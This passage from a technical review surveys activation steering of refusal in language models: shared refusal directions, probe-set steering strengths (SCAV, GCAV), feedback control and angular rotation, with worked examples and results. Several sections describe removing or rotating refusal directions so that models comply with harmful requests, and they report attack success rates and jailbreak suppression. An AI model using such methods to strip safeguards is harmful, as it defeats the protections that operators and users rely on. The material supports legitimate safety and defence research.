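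At such strengths the models refuse almost every request, so the directions' effects could differ only slightly. The milder cases are more informative. With the direction for incomplete requests, Llama refused 65% of the requests it should refuse and 70% of those it should answer, while Qwen refused 50% and 47%. In these cases too, the direction did not help either model tell the two groups apart.

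The wording of the refusals varied with the direction used. The direction taken from questions that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced mentions of harm and illegality.

Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large set. They found a small core of features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features particular to one kind or a few. On this account, each difference in means contains the core, which makes the model refuse, and part of the tail, which affects how it refuses. Directions built from the ten features most typical of each kind also raised refusals on both groups of requests. Random features had a much weaker effect.

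Removing the directions reveals differences that adding them does not. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single kind of request stopped at most 14.1% of refusals across the mixed test set, while removing one computed from all 11 kinds stopped 81.1%. Adding any vector that contains enough of the shared core can start a refusal, but removing a vector computed from one kind of request leaves too much of the rest in place to stop refusals generally.

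A comparison across 11 datasets confounds the reason for refusing with the topic. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* avoids this with 213 matched sets of four requests. In each set, one request asks about something fictional, such as the phone number of a person who does not exist, and another asks for comparable information that is real but sensitive. The other two are harmless, answerable versions of these requests with nearly the same wording. Across six models, the directions for lack of knowledge and for safety had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

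A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to one reason for refusing became clear mainly in the last layers. The researchers conclude that a model computes the decision to refuse before the specific reason.

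Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added a third reason for abstaining, ambiguity. For each reason, they computed an "abstention direction" from 64 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair shared a sentence template and differed only in the phrase that called for abstaining. In Qwen3-4B, the most effective directions for knowledge and safety had a cosine similarity of only 0.19. The ambiguity direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the knowledge direction and 0.09 with the safety direction.

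That is far below the 0.70 to 0.79 found for what sounds like the same comparison of knowledge with safety. The models differ, but the prompts probably matter too. The September study matched its knowledge and safety requests to each other and reported the cosine at the layer where the two directions agreed most. Itai and colleagues matched questions only within each reason for refusal, used different datasets for different reasons, and compared directions from different layers. A low cosine between two refusal directions may therefore reflect the prompts as much as the model.

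Directions with a low cosine similarity can still have overlapping effects. Steering with the knowledge or safety direction changed how often the model abstained for all three reasons, while steering with the ambiguity direction affected knowledge questions but not safety refusals. In one example, the model expressed uncertainty about who had played a film character the researchers had invented. After they subtracted the safety direction, it confidently named a nonexistent actress.

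### How many directions does steering need?

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that, used together, can reliably bring it about and suppress it. Each added direction should improve control up to that number, but add little after it. The researchers tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and counted a steered reply as a success only if it was coherent.

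For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough to come close to the best result for both inducing and suppressing refusal. Different directions could do this, since three extraction methods worked in Qwen and two in Llama. One of the Qwen methods, principal component analysis, subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless requests before looking for directions, so it does not simply recover the usual vector.

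The researchers then instructed the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Removing even five directions computed for this kind of refusal did not stop it in Llama, and damaged the text in Qwen. Removing the safety directions also had little effect. This fits the 2024 finding that Llama 2 could still refuse without the refusal direction when its system prompt urged caution.

It is doubtful that this makes refusal many-dimensional. A model told to decline physics questions may be following an instruction more than refusing in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues also extracted the safety directions from requests alone and the other directions from requests with finished replies, so the difference in method could account for part of the contrast. They tested two models, with 50 queries in each setting.

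For safety refusals, though, the study is the best support for the single direction as a working approximation. Defenders of the single direction can accept the cones, the separate harm signal and the 11 kinds of refusal, and still argue that one well-chosen vector controls refusal about as well as five. Even Joad and colleagues, whose title disputes the single direction, describe steering as one control knob. The argument is sound for control but doesn't extend to how the model arrives at a refusal, because a single vector can change a decision that depends on several signals, as in the example with the sum.

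### Why training may concentrate the signal

It is not obvious why refusals on such different subjects should share a direction at all. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces it to the way refusals begin. Developers train models on harmful requests paired with refusals, many of which start with the same token. For the first token r of a refusal, training pushes the last layer's activation in the direction

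w_r − Σ pₖwₖ

Here w_r is the vector the model uses to score token r, and the sum is the average of all tokens' vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for those tokens. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example contributes the same w_r, and the pushes tend to point in similar directions. Training changes activations only indirectly, through the weights, so the effect on earlier layers is less simple, but Labunets found that the resulting changes there also partly followed the refusal direction.

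To measure how spread out the changes are, Labunets uses stable rank: the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by the part that lies along their strongest direction. It is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line and 4 if they spread evenly over four directions at right angles. For a table that records only which token opens each refusal, the formula reduces to

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common token)

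Dividing 1 by the share of refusals that use the most common opening gives 4 when four openings are equally common. If 80% of refusals start with "I", it gives 1.25, however varied the rest are. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model with published training checkpoints, the activations on 60 harmful prompts, after subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts, had a stable rank (a rough count of the directions they spread across) of about 1 to 3.

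Labunets then varied the openings directly by training separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals used to train each copy had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing the difference in means stopped fewer of their refusals.

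One direction may dominate partly because refusals tend to be worded alike, and models with more varied refusals may show this less. The evidence comes from a few dozen questions put to a single one-billion-parameter model. Labunets tested removing only one vector, although an attacker with access to the weights could remove several, and considers varied refusals alone unlikely to be a complete defence. It is also unknown whether spreading the refusal signal across several directions would make a model respond less to a vector that an operator adds to strengthen refusal.

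### Defending with one vector

A defence can work by adding any vector that contains enough of the shared core, even if it isn't the one true refusal direction, and researchers have obtained such vectors in many ways. The difficulty is getting the model to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that switching to the direction for another kind of refusal will change the tone of the replies but won't stop the model from refusing harmless requests. Training the vector may help more. On XSTest, Wollschläger and colleagues' trained direction gave a higher refusal rate on harmful requests than the difference in means did at the same level of over-refusal.

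Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal signal may leave the harmfulness signal in place. A defence could therefore use the harmfulness signal to decide when to intervene, then steer along the refusal direction to make the model refuse, as some later defences do. Steering along the harmfulness direction instead would be risky because it rarely made Llama refuse in Wu and colleagues' test.

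The overlap between reasons for refusing also limits how precisely an operator can reduce refusal. Subtracting a direction to correct a model's needless caution may lead it to invent facts, as happened with the actress. Itai and colleagues warn that trying to reduce excessive abstention could also weaken the model's safety refusals.

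## How can a classifier set the steering strength for each prompt?

Adding a fixed vector steers every prompt with the same strength. Researchers usually choose that strength by trying each coefficient on a fixed list and keeping the one whose outputs score best, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes. A probe's output shows how far an activation is from where the operator wants it, so the operator can use it to calculate the strength for each prompt instead.

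SCAV, the safety concept activation vector of Xu and colleagues, works this way. At each layer, they train a logistic probe on the activations for harmful and harmless requests:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here p is the probe's estimated probability that the model treats the request as harmful. Training sets the vector w and the number b. The activations with p = 0.5 form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it. SCAV uses w as the steering direction.

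Xu and colleagues published SCAV to expose weaknesses in safety training, and they used it to lower refusal in their experiments. When they judged outputs by keyword matching, five pairs of harmful and harmless prompts were enough to train the probes. On one set of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 flagged language flaws such as repetition in 2% of the outputs steered with SCAV and 44% of those steered with representation engineering. The gap was smaller with human raters, who found flaws in 12% and 36%.

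In Llama 2 and Vicuna, the probes classified over 95% of test requests correctly from the 10th or 11th layer onwards. SCAV doesn't steer layers where the probe is inaccurate, because the normal to an inaccurate probe's decision boundary is an unreliable steering direction. The probes might have told harmful and harmless requests apart by style, since GPT-4 wrote the harmless ones and the harmful ones came from public datasets. But accuracy was much lower in Alpaca, a model without safety alignment, which suggests that style doesn't fully explain the high accuracy in the other two models.

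### The smallest change that reaches a target

Suppose an operator wants to raise p to at least a target p₀ with the smallest possible change to the activation. Let the change have length α and direction v, where v has length 1. The inverse of the sigmoid is logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), so the requirement is

w · (h + αv) + b ≥ logit(p₀)

or, after rearranging,

α(w · v) ≥ logit(p₀) − b − w · h

The right-hand side is the shortfall. If it is zero or negative, the activation already meets the target and α can be zero. Otherwise, α is smallest when w · v is largest, which happens when v points the same way as w. Then w · v equals ‖w‖, the length of w, and the strength is

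α = max(0, (logit(p₀) − b − w · h) / ‖w‖)

With w = (1.5, 0, 0), b = −3 and p₀ = 0.99, whose logit is about 4.60, the earlier example h = (2, 3, 6) gives w · h = 3, so the strength is (4.60 + 3 − 3) / 1.5, or about 3.06. This probe uses only the first entry of h, and the table shows the results as that entry varies. The values 1 and 5 are the harmless and harmful averages from the earlier example.

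| First entry of h | p before steering | Strength | First entry after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0001 | 9.06 | 5.06 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.06 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.06 | 5.06 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0 | 6 |

The formula therefore raises every activation below 5.06 to exactly 5.06 and leaves the rest unchanged. This solves the problem with a fixed vector, which shifts every activation by the same amount wherever it starts, but the operator still has to choose p₀. Setting p₀ to 0.9999 would raise the minimum to 8.14, well above the average for harmful requests.

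Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, derive the same rule from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within set limits. They apply it at several layers for each token the model generates. A change at one layer alters the input to later layers, so making the smallest change at each layer may not produce the smallest change overall. They still work layer by layer because finding the overall minimum would require a slow backward pass for each token.

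Methods that use a probe to set the steering strength can guarantee that the steered activation gets an acceptable probe score. Extending that guarantee to the generated text, which is what matters for refusal, requires much stricter assumptions. A probe score of 0.99 doesn't mean that the model will refuse 99 times out of 100.

### Probe, mean difference or principal component?

The formula gives the shortest path across the probe's boundary, but the direction of that path may not be the best one for steering. The main alternatives are the difference in means and the principal component, which is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The version of representation engineering that Xu and colleagues compare with SCAV uses the principal component of differences between activations.

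The three directions agree when harmful and harmless activations differ mainly along one line and vary little in other ways. They diverge when an unrelated property, such as a request's length, also changes the activations a lot. Suppose length adds the same amount t to the first two entries of each activation. Harmful requests then have activations (5 + t, 3 + t, 6) and harmless ones have (1 + t, 3 + t, 6), where t varies widely in both groups and averages zero.

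The difference in means still points along (1, 0, 0). But the first entry alone no longer separates the groups, because a long harmless request can have a higher first entry than a short harmful one. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels t and leaves 2 for every harmful request and −2 for every harmless one, so a good probe would point close to (1, −1, 0), at 45 degrees to the difference in means. The principal component of the activations would lie close to (1, 1, 0), the direction in which t moves them. Steering along (1, 1, 0) makes a request look longer without bringing it closer to the other group.

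The probe's direction also has a drawback, because steering along it changes a request's apparent length as well as its apparent harmfulness. Moving the average harmless request to the harmful line takes a change of size 4 along the difference in means, which gives (5, 3, 6), but only about 2.8 along the probe's direction, which gives (3, 1, 6). That second point belongs to a harmful request with t = −2.

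In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) argue for steering with the difference in means. They prove that if every prompt must receive the same vector, this vector minimises the average squared distance between the steered and desired activations. In a multiple-choice test of refusal on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, it gave 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier's direction and 64% for the principal component of the differences.

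The proof does not cover SCAV, which gives each prompt a different strength. The test is also somewhat unfair to the classifier. Im and Li tried multipliers from 0.5 to 3 for every method, but the original vectors had different lengths, and in their illustration the classifier's vector was much too short. Some of the ten-point gap may therefore come from differences in steering strength. The principal component's poor result is more credible, because plots of activations for another behaviour showed the two groups separating in a direction almost perpendicular to it. Xu and colleagues add that the component's sign can flip between runs, making it steer the wrong way.

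The probe's direction is often close to the difference in means. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found that the two directions aligned closely at every layer, for both honesty and compassion. Braun notes that a probe can separate the groups better when their averages are a poor guide to the difference between them. With clean, well-matched prompts, the two directions may work about equally well, and the probe's main advantage is that it also provides b and ‖w‖, from which the strength can be calculated.

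### The length of w

The strength depends on ‖w‖, which the training data may not determine. If a boundary separates the two groups perfectly, multiplying w and b by 10 keeps the boundary in place but moves every predicted probability closer to 0 or 1. This lowers the probe's training loss, so w can grow indefinitely unless something limits its size. Perfect separation is common when activations have thousands of entries and the training set has a few hundred prompts.

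In the worked example, doubling w to (3, 0, 0) and b to −6 leaves the classification of every request unchanged but halves the strength for (2, 3, 6) from 3.06 to 1.53. Two probes with the same boundary can therefore give very different steering strengths for the same target probability.

The standard remedy is regularisation, a penalty on the length of w during training. A heavier penalty makes w shorter, which makes the pushes larger if the boundary stays the same. For each model, layer and concept, *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the penalty that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. The probes were tested on six models and six concepts, including sarcasm and hate speech but not refusal. At each model's best layer, they averaged 86.6% accuracy, about 4 points more than a classifier based on the difference in means and 3 points more than a probe with a fixed penalty.

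Tuning the penalty also made the direction more stable. When the researchers repeatedly dropped a fifth of the examples and retrained, the typical cosine between directions from different runs was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty. The difference-in-means direction was even more stable on average, as expected, since it is computed from averages.

Gao and colleagues then steered with the closed-form rule, aiming for probabilities of about 0.9999 or 0.0001. The probe reached its target every time, which the formula all but ensures. The median strength ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 depending on the concept and direction, but the largest was 249. A strength that large could easily make the text incoherent, and the formula has no upper limit. Choosing the penalty by accuracy doesn't address this directly, since accuracy depends on where the boundary lies, not on how confident the probe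 is on either side of it.

### From safety to other concepts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalized SCAV's rule in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method, GCAV, can add or remove any concept that a probe can detect. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, topic and style, typically on about 100 pairs of prompts.

On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in the test set, the better of two versions of GCAV cut the average toxicity score of Llama 2 7B's chat model from 0.181 to 0.088, while adding a fixed vector cut it only to 0.162. GCAV made the text somewhat less fluent, raising perplexity from 13.7 to 21.3, but the fixed vector raised it to 34.1. On the base model, which has no chat training, the better version of GCAV cut toxicity only from 0.415 to 0.349.

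Results for sentiment were closer. When the chat model had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, GCAV succeeded 56% of the time, the fixed vector 42%, and a simple instruction in the prompt 53%. Calculating the strength may therefore work better than using a fixed vector, but only slightly better than giving an instruction. It is unclear how much of the gain over the fixed vector is due to the formula, because the two methods also used different directions. The fixed vector came from pairs of prompts, and GCAV's came from a probe.

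Zhang and colleagues' method can also steer several concepts at once. Steering one concept may change another probe's reading, so the method uses a numerical solver to find the smallest set of strengths that meets all the targets. As they increased the strength of a sports vector, control of formality and sentiment stayed fairly steady, but it varied widely with fixed vectors. Steering towards a topic did not necessarily stop refusals. With the sports vector, the model still declined to explain how to make a bomb, but it also warned against "dangerous sports equipment".

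### Feedback during generation

A steering strength calculated from the prompt can be wrong by the middle of the reply. Cheng and Amo Alonso instead recalculate it for every token as the model writes. Wu and colleagues also recalculate it, reducing it towards zero as the activation approaches the target.

In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) use probes to estimate, after each token, the probability that the text has departed from the desired behaviour. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the system deletes the last ten tokens and rewrites them with steering, at a strength proportional to the probability. They tested the method on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 7B, then removed parts of it to see which ones mattered. The open-ended score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

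| Version | Open-ended score | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% | 33.4% |
| Same strength for every reply | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| Decision and strength based on the question alone | 72.6% | 41.9% |
| Full method without deleting tokens | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Full method with a fixed strength | 82.1% | 43.0% |
| Full method | 80.6% | 48.7% |

In open-ended answers, the timing of steering mattered more than its exact strength. A fixed strength, applied only after the probes had flagged a reply, did slightly better than a calculated one. Steering without deleting the faulty tokens did worse than no steering. The calculated strength helped on multiple-choice questions.

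These results may not carry over to refusal. Cheng and colleagues point out that a question rarely reveals whether the model will answer it truthfully, but a request often reveals whether it is harmful. So a defence might lose less by deciding at the start. Deleting tokens could still help with jailbreaks whose harmful purpose becomes clear only in the reply.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) also uses feedback, but from layer to layer. It adapts the PID controller, which engineers use to keep machines at a set speed or temperature. The steering vector at each layer combines the current difference in means, the sum of the differences at earlier layers and the latest change in the difference. The sum corrects persistent errors, and the last term limits overshooting. The researchers use this feedback to compute the vectors from training prompts,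 not to monitor a particular reply, so it solves a different problem from SCAV's.

### Using the rule as a defence

When Zhang and colleagues removed toxicity, the steering strength tended to rise with the toxicity of the prompt, which is what an operator would want. Raising refusal reverses the pattern, so requests that look less harmful receive a larger push. In the worked example, the average harmful request receives a push of 0.06, the average harmless one receives 4.06, and the request at −4, which looks least harmful of all, receives 9.06.

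Applied to every prompt, the rule would therefore steer harmless requests the most, although they need it least. It would also bring them to the same level as harmful requests, erasing the difference that the probe detects. Even a fixed vector preserves that difference. Adding 4 moves the two averages to 5 and 9, though the model may well refuse both kinds of request.

Herbster and colleagues ran into a related problem when they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty. They tested two rules that act only on tokens below the probe's boundary. The first moves each of these tokens to a fixed target among the honest examples. The second reflects each token across the boundary, so one that was just below it ends up just above. The first rule reduced the model's general abilities because ordinary text, neither honest nor dishonest, often fell near or below the boundary and was steered unnecessarily.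 The second rule did less harm to those abilities.

However, the mirror rule would be a poor choice for refusal. The boundary in the worked example is at 2, so reflection would move a request from 1 to 3 but one from −4 to 8, beyond the average harmful request. The shift is small only for requests close to the boundary, and the high accuracy of SCAV's probes suggests that most harmless requests lie well away from it.

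The rule therefore needs a gate that allows steering only for harmful requests. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds another reason for a gate, which is that a prompt unlike anything in the contrastive data can still receive a large coefficient. Its method weakens or switches off steering for such prompts. With a reliable gate, the formula becomes useful. If a jailbreak had lowered a harmful request's first entry to 0, the strength would be 5.06. A plainly worded harmful request with a first entry of 5 would get almost no steering, but the model would probably refuse it anyway.

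This works only if the probe measures refusal, but SCAV's probe learns from requests labeled harmful or harmless. If a jailbreak suppressed only the refusal signal, a harmfulness probe would still give the request a high p, so the formula would add little or no steering even though the model was about to answer.

A probe for refusal would need labels that describe what the model did. The two versions of GCAV differ in whether they check this. One learns from prompts meant to produce toxic or harmless text, and the other keeps only the prompts whose replies turned out as intended. On the most toxic prompts, the version that checks replies scored better with the chat model (0.088 against 0.123, where lower is better) but worse with the base model (0.396 against 0.349), so the evidence that checking helps is mixed.

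The argument is stronger for refusal, because a jailbreak is by definition a case where the model complies with a harmful request. But a refusal probe would give low readings for both successful jailbreaks and ordinary harmless requests, so it could not be used to decide whether to steer. The most natural arrangement is to use a harmfulness probe to decide whether to steer and a refusal probe to decide how strongly.

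## How does angular steering set the strength by rotation?

Angular steering expresses steering strength as an angle. Unlike a steering coefficient, an angle has the same range, 0 to 360 degrees, at every layer and in every model. Vu and Nguyen choose a plane in activation space and rotate the part of each activation that lies in the plane to an angle the operator sets. The part outside the plane stays the same.

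### What attention and the MLP read

In most current models, attention and the MLP don't read the residual stream directly. They read a normalised copy of it, usually made with a formula called RMSNorm:

Norm(h) = h / RMS(h), with each entry then multiplied by a learned weight

RMS(h) is the square root of the average squared entry. For h = (2, 3, 6), it is √(49/3), or about 4.04, and dividing h by it gives the copy (0.49, 0.74, 1.48) before the weights are applied. This step removes the activation's length but keeps its direction, so an activation ten times as long, (20, 30, 60), gives exactly the same copy.

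Vu and Nguyen take this as a reason to steer by direction alone. In each layer, they edit the normalised copy of the residual stream at both places where a component reads it. They leave the residual stream itself unedited, so the next component makes a fresh copy from it, and the operator has to steer that copy too.

### Choosing the plane

The researchers ran 416 harmful requests from AdvBench and 512 harmless ones from Alpaca through each model and recorded the normalised activations at the last token. At each reading point, they took the difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations as a candidate direction. With two reading points per layer, a 32-layer model yields 64 candidates. They left out the end of the model, where the refusal signal spikes again. A last filtering step before the output may cause this spike.

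Vu and Nguyen kept the remaining candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to all the others. Arditi and colleagues had instead tested how each candidate changed the model's replies. That takes more computing but measures the effect that matters, whereas similarity between layers shows only that a direction is stable. Vu and Nguyen accept that a more careful choice might steer better, but say they wanted to study control, not to maximise performance.

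The chosen direction, scaled to length 1, is the first axis of the steering plane, b₁. The second axis comes from the principal component of the candidates, the direction c along which they vary most from layer to layer. Subtracting the part of c that lies along b₁ leaves a vector at right angles to it:

b₂ = c − (c · b₁)b₁, scaled to length 1

The plane therefore contains a typical refusal direction and the main way that direction changes across the model's layers. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the candidate directions trace a smooth path across the plane. This plane is not guaranteed to be the best one, and Vu and Nguyen list the choice as a limitation of the method.

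### Turning to a target angle

Let h_P be the part of the activation in the plane and θ the target angle, measured from b₁. The steered activation is

h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

The formula replaces the part in the plane with one of the same length at angle θ. In the running example, b₁ is the refusal direction d = (1, 0, 0). Suppose b₂ = (0, 1, 0). The part of h = (2, 3, 6) in the plane is then (2, 3, 0), which has length √13, or 3.61, and lies at 56 degrees. A target of 0 degrees turns h into (3.61, 0, 6), whose length is still √(13 + 36) = 7. A target of 90 degrees gives (0, 3.61, 6), which has no component along d, and 180 degrees gives (−3.61, 0, 6).

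No target can raise the first entry above 3.61. The effect is limited by the share of the activation that lies in the plane, so the angle between h and d can fall from 73 degrees only to 59. The cap is probably much tighter in a real model, because two axes out of several thousand are unlikely to hold much of an activation. If the plane held 4% of the squared length, the cosine between h and d would stay between -0.2 and 0.2, and the angle between 78 and 102 degrees. The cap protects the rest of the activation from an excessive push, but an operator who needs a stronger push than it allows cannot get one by choosing another angle, whereas a coefficient can always be increased.

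The same target moves different requests by different amounts:

| Activation | Length in the plane | After turning to 0 degrees | Angle with d, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 3, 6) | 5.00 | (5.00, 0, 6) | 121° → 50° |
| (1, 3, 6), harmless average | 3.16 | (3.16, 0, 6) | 82° → 62° |
| (2, 3, 6) | 3.61 | (3.61, 0, 6) | 73° → 59° |
| (5, 3, 6), harmful average | 5.83 | (5.83, 0, 6) | 53° → 46° |

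The request at −4 started furthest from refusal but ends with a larger refusal component than the harmless average or h. The formula keeps the activation's length in the plane and discards its original direction, so an activation that pointed strongly away from refusal gets a large component toward it.

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applied angular steering to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and measured an average gain of only 2.2 percentage points. The paper attributes this to rotation sending every input to one fixed angle, which suits a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal better than a graded one. But the test steered a single layer, while Vu and Nguyen steer at every layer, which may explain part of the weak result.

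### The adaptive mask

Adaptive angular steering, the version that Vu and Nguyen used for most of their experiments, rotates an activation only if its projection on b₁ is positive, though an operator can move that threshold. In the table, it would leave the request at −4 unchanged and rotate the other three.

The harmless average in the example has a positive first entry, so the mask would still allow it to be rotated. This seems to be less of a problem in real models. Vu and Nguyen plotted normalised activations and found that, at least in the layers where the signal was clear, harmful requests tended to fall on the positive side of the refusal direction and harmless ones on the negative side. In those layers, the mask therefore limits rotation mostly to harmful requests.

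The mask steers only activations that already lean towards refusal, which suits an operator who wants to reduce refusal but not one who wants to defend against jailbreaks. This is an inference from the formula, since the researchers did not test the mask against jailbreaks. A harmful request whose activation leans towards refusal will probably be refused anyway, while a jailbreak that has pushed the activation below zero on the refusal direction gets no steering. Reversing the mask would steer that jailbreak, but also nearly every ordinary request.

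A defence that rotates activations needs a separate way to decide when to act. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) describes one attempt, CAM-Steer, which computes risk scores for several categories of harm. In plots of the activations, harmful requests rotated clearly while benign ones moved little. CAM-Steer also blocked more attacks than a matched method that added a vector, although both left benign activations largely in place.

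### Are addition and ablation special cases?

Vu and Nguyen present activation addition and directional ablation as restricted forms of rotation. The derivation starts by splitting an activation into its part along d and the remainder, h⊥:

h = (h · d)d + h⊥

For (2, 3, 6), these parts are 2d and (0, 3, 6), and the remainder has length 6.71. Adding αd changes only the first part:

h + αd = (h · d + α)d + h⊥

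The result still lies in the plane that contains h and d, at a new angle θ′ from d:

tan θ′ = ‖h⊥‖ / (h · d + α)

With α = 3, the tangent of the angle to d is 6.71/5, which gives the 53 degrees found earlier. Scaling the result, (5, 3, 6), back to length 7 gives (4.18, 2.51, 5.02), the same vector we get by turning h 20 degrees towards d. Ablation leaves (0, 3, 6), which becomes (0, 3.13, 6.26) at length 7, still at 90 degrees to d. Addition can reach any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, because no coefficient removes the part of h perpendicular to d. Ablation can reach only 90 degrees.

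The equivalence depends on restoring the length in that last step. RMSNorm does this for any component that reads the edited activation, but the residual stream keeps the new length. If the edit makes the vector longer, whatever later layers add to it has a smaller relative effect.

It also depends on the plane. The plane in the derivation contains h, so it changes with every token, while angular steering uses one fixed plane. In the example, every rotation in the fixed plane leaves the third entry at 6. Rescaled addition changed that entry to 5.02 and rescaled ablation changed it to 6.26, so no target angle can reproduce either result. Addition and ablation are therefore special cases of rotation, but not of angular steering as Vu and Nguyen define it.

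The difference matters in practice. The researchers also rotated activations in each token's own plane, and recorded the perplexity of the output at each angle. The table gives the highest value anywhere on the circle:

| Model | No steering | Fixed plane | Token's own plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.2 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
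| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

Exam scores also fell sharply in the token's own plane, except near 90 degrees, the angle that corresponds to ablation. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to interference, since a plane that contains the activation also contains whatever unrelated features dominate it. Put more simply, the token's own plane holds the whole activation, so a target of 0 degrees turns (2, 3, 6) into (7, 0, 0) and removes everything except refusal. A rotation in the fixed plane changes only the part of the activation that lies in that plane.

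### Around the circle

Vu and Nguyen tested how replies change with the angle by steering the six models in the table (3 to 14 billion parameters) to angles 10 degrees apart around the circle. They used the adaptive version and 104 AdvBench requests that had not been used to find the plane. Each model mostly refused in one arc of the circle and mostly complied in the opposite arc. The effect was strongest near the middle of each arc and faded towards the edges.

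A larger model sorted the replies into four kinds: refusals, direct answers, indirect answers that begin reluctantly and then comply, and redirections that offer something harmless instead. In five of the six models, refusals were most common across one range of angles. As the angle changed further, they gave way to redirections and then to direct or indirect answers. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was asked for a hoax website meant to cause panic, it refused at one angle and at another offered a site that teaches people to spot misinformation. The strength of steering can therefore affect the form of a refusal as well as its frequency. In a separate test, the researchers also changed the angle to move the tone of replies gradually from sad to happy and from angry to calm.

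Gemma 2 9B followed the general pattern but responded least, possibly because of the cap. If the fixed plane holds little of Gemma's activations, no angle will move them far. In that plane, the perplexity of Gemma's output stayed between 2.12 and 2.25 through the full circle, which suggests that the rotation changed little. In each token's own plane, however, Gemma could be steered as strongly as the other models.

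The experiment gives better evidence about removing refusal than about adding it. Without steering, the models already refused between 79% and 100% of the 104 requests, as measured by phrase matching, which left little room for the refusal arc to increase refusals. Testing the arc as a defence would require jailbreaks that succeed against the unsteered model and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

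How well steering works depends on the choice of plane. In a plane made of two random directions, steering had little or no effect on five models and made the sixth, Qwen 2.5 3B, erratic and often incoherent. Pairing the refusal direction with a random second axis also weakened control in most models and made the transitions less smooth. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen still responded well, and in Llama 3.2 3B the refusal arc moved to other angles. The cap may also explain part of this, because an activation has almost no component along a random axis, which leaves little to rotate beyond its component along the refusal direction.

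Without the mask, the models with 7 billion parameters or more wrote coherent text at every angle, but the two 3-billion-parameter models often produced broken text across a wide arc. These two sometimes still refused English requests, but in other languages, mainly Chinese for Qwen and various languages for Llama. With the mask, perplexity was lower and steadier, but Qwen 2.5 3B still lost accuracy on every exam over a third of the circle, while the other models mostly kept their scores.

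Those exam results offer limited reassurance for a defence, because exam questions are harmless and many of their activations may fall on the negative side of the refusal direction, where the mask prevents any rotation. A defence with a different trigger would need new exam tests. Adaptive steering slowed text generation by less than 4%.

### A fixed turn at selected layers

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) changes two parts of the method. One change is to turn every activation by the same angle instead of turning them all to the same target angle. An offset of −56 degrees takes (2, 3, 6) to (3.61, 0, 6), just as a target of 0 degrees does. But it takes the request at −4 to about (0.3, 5.0, 6), whereas a target of 0 degrees takes it to (5, 0, 6). Requests that pointed in different directions within the plane still do so afterwards, and turning back by the same angle restores each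 original activation exactly. Steering to a target angle can't be reversed this way, because it leaves all activations pointing in the same direction within the plane.

A fixed offset of 180 degrees reverses the refusal component of every activation, so it should push harmful requests away from refusal and harmless ones towards it. But in Dang and Ngo's tests, accuracy on exam questions stayed close to normal at the offsets that most reduced refusal. Either harmful and harmless requests do not respond as symmetrically as the geometry suggests, or exam questions are too unrelated to refusal to show the effect.

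The other change is to steer only some layers. Dang and Ngo project the average harmful and average harmless activations onto the refusal direction and select the layers where the two projections have opposite signs. In early layers, both projections are near zero and the groups overlap. In the middle layers, the groups separate clearly and their projections have opposite signs. This separation weakens towards the last layers.

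They tested this choice on three models, using the same offset and changing only the set of layers. These are attack success rates on harmful requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier:

| Layers steered | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
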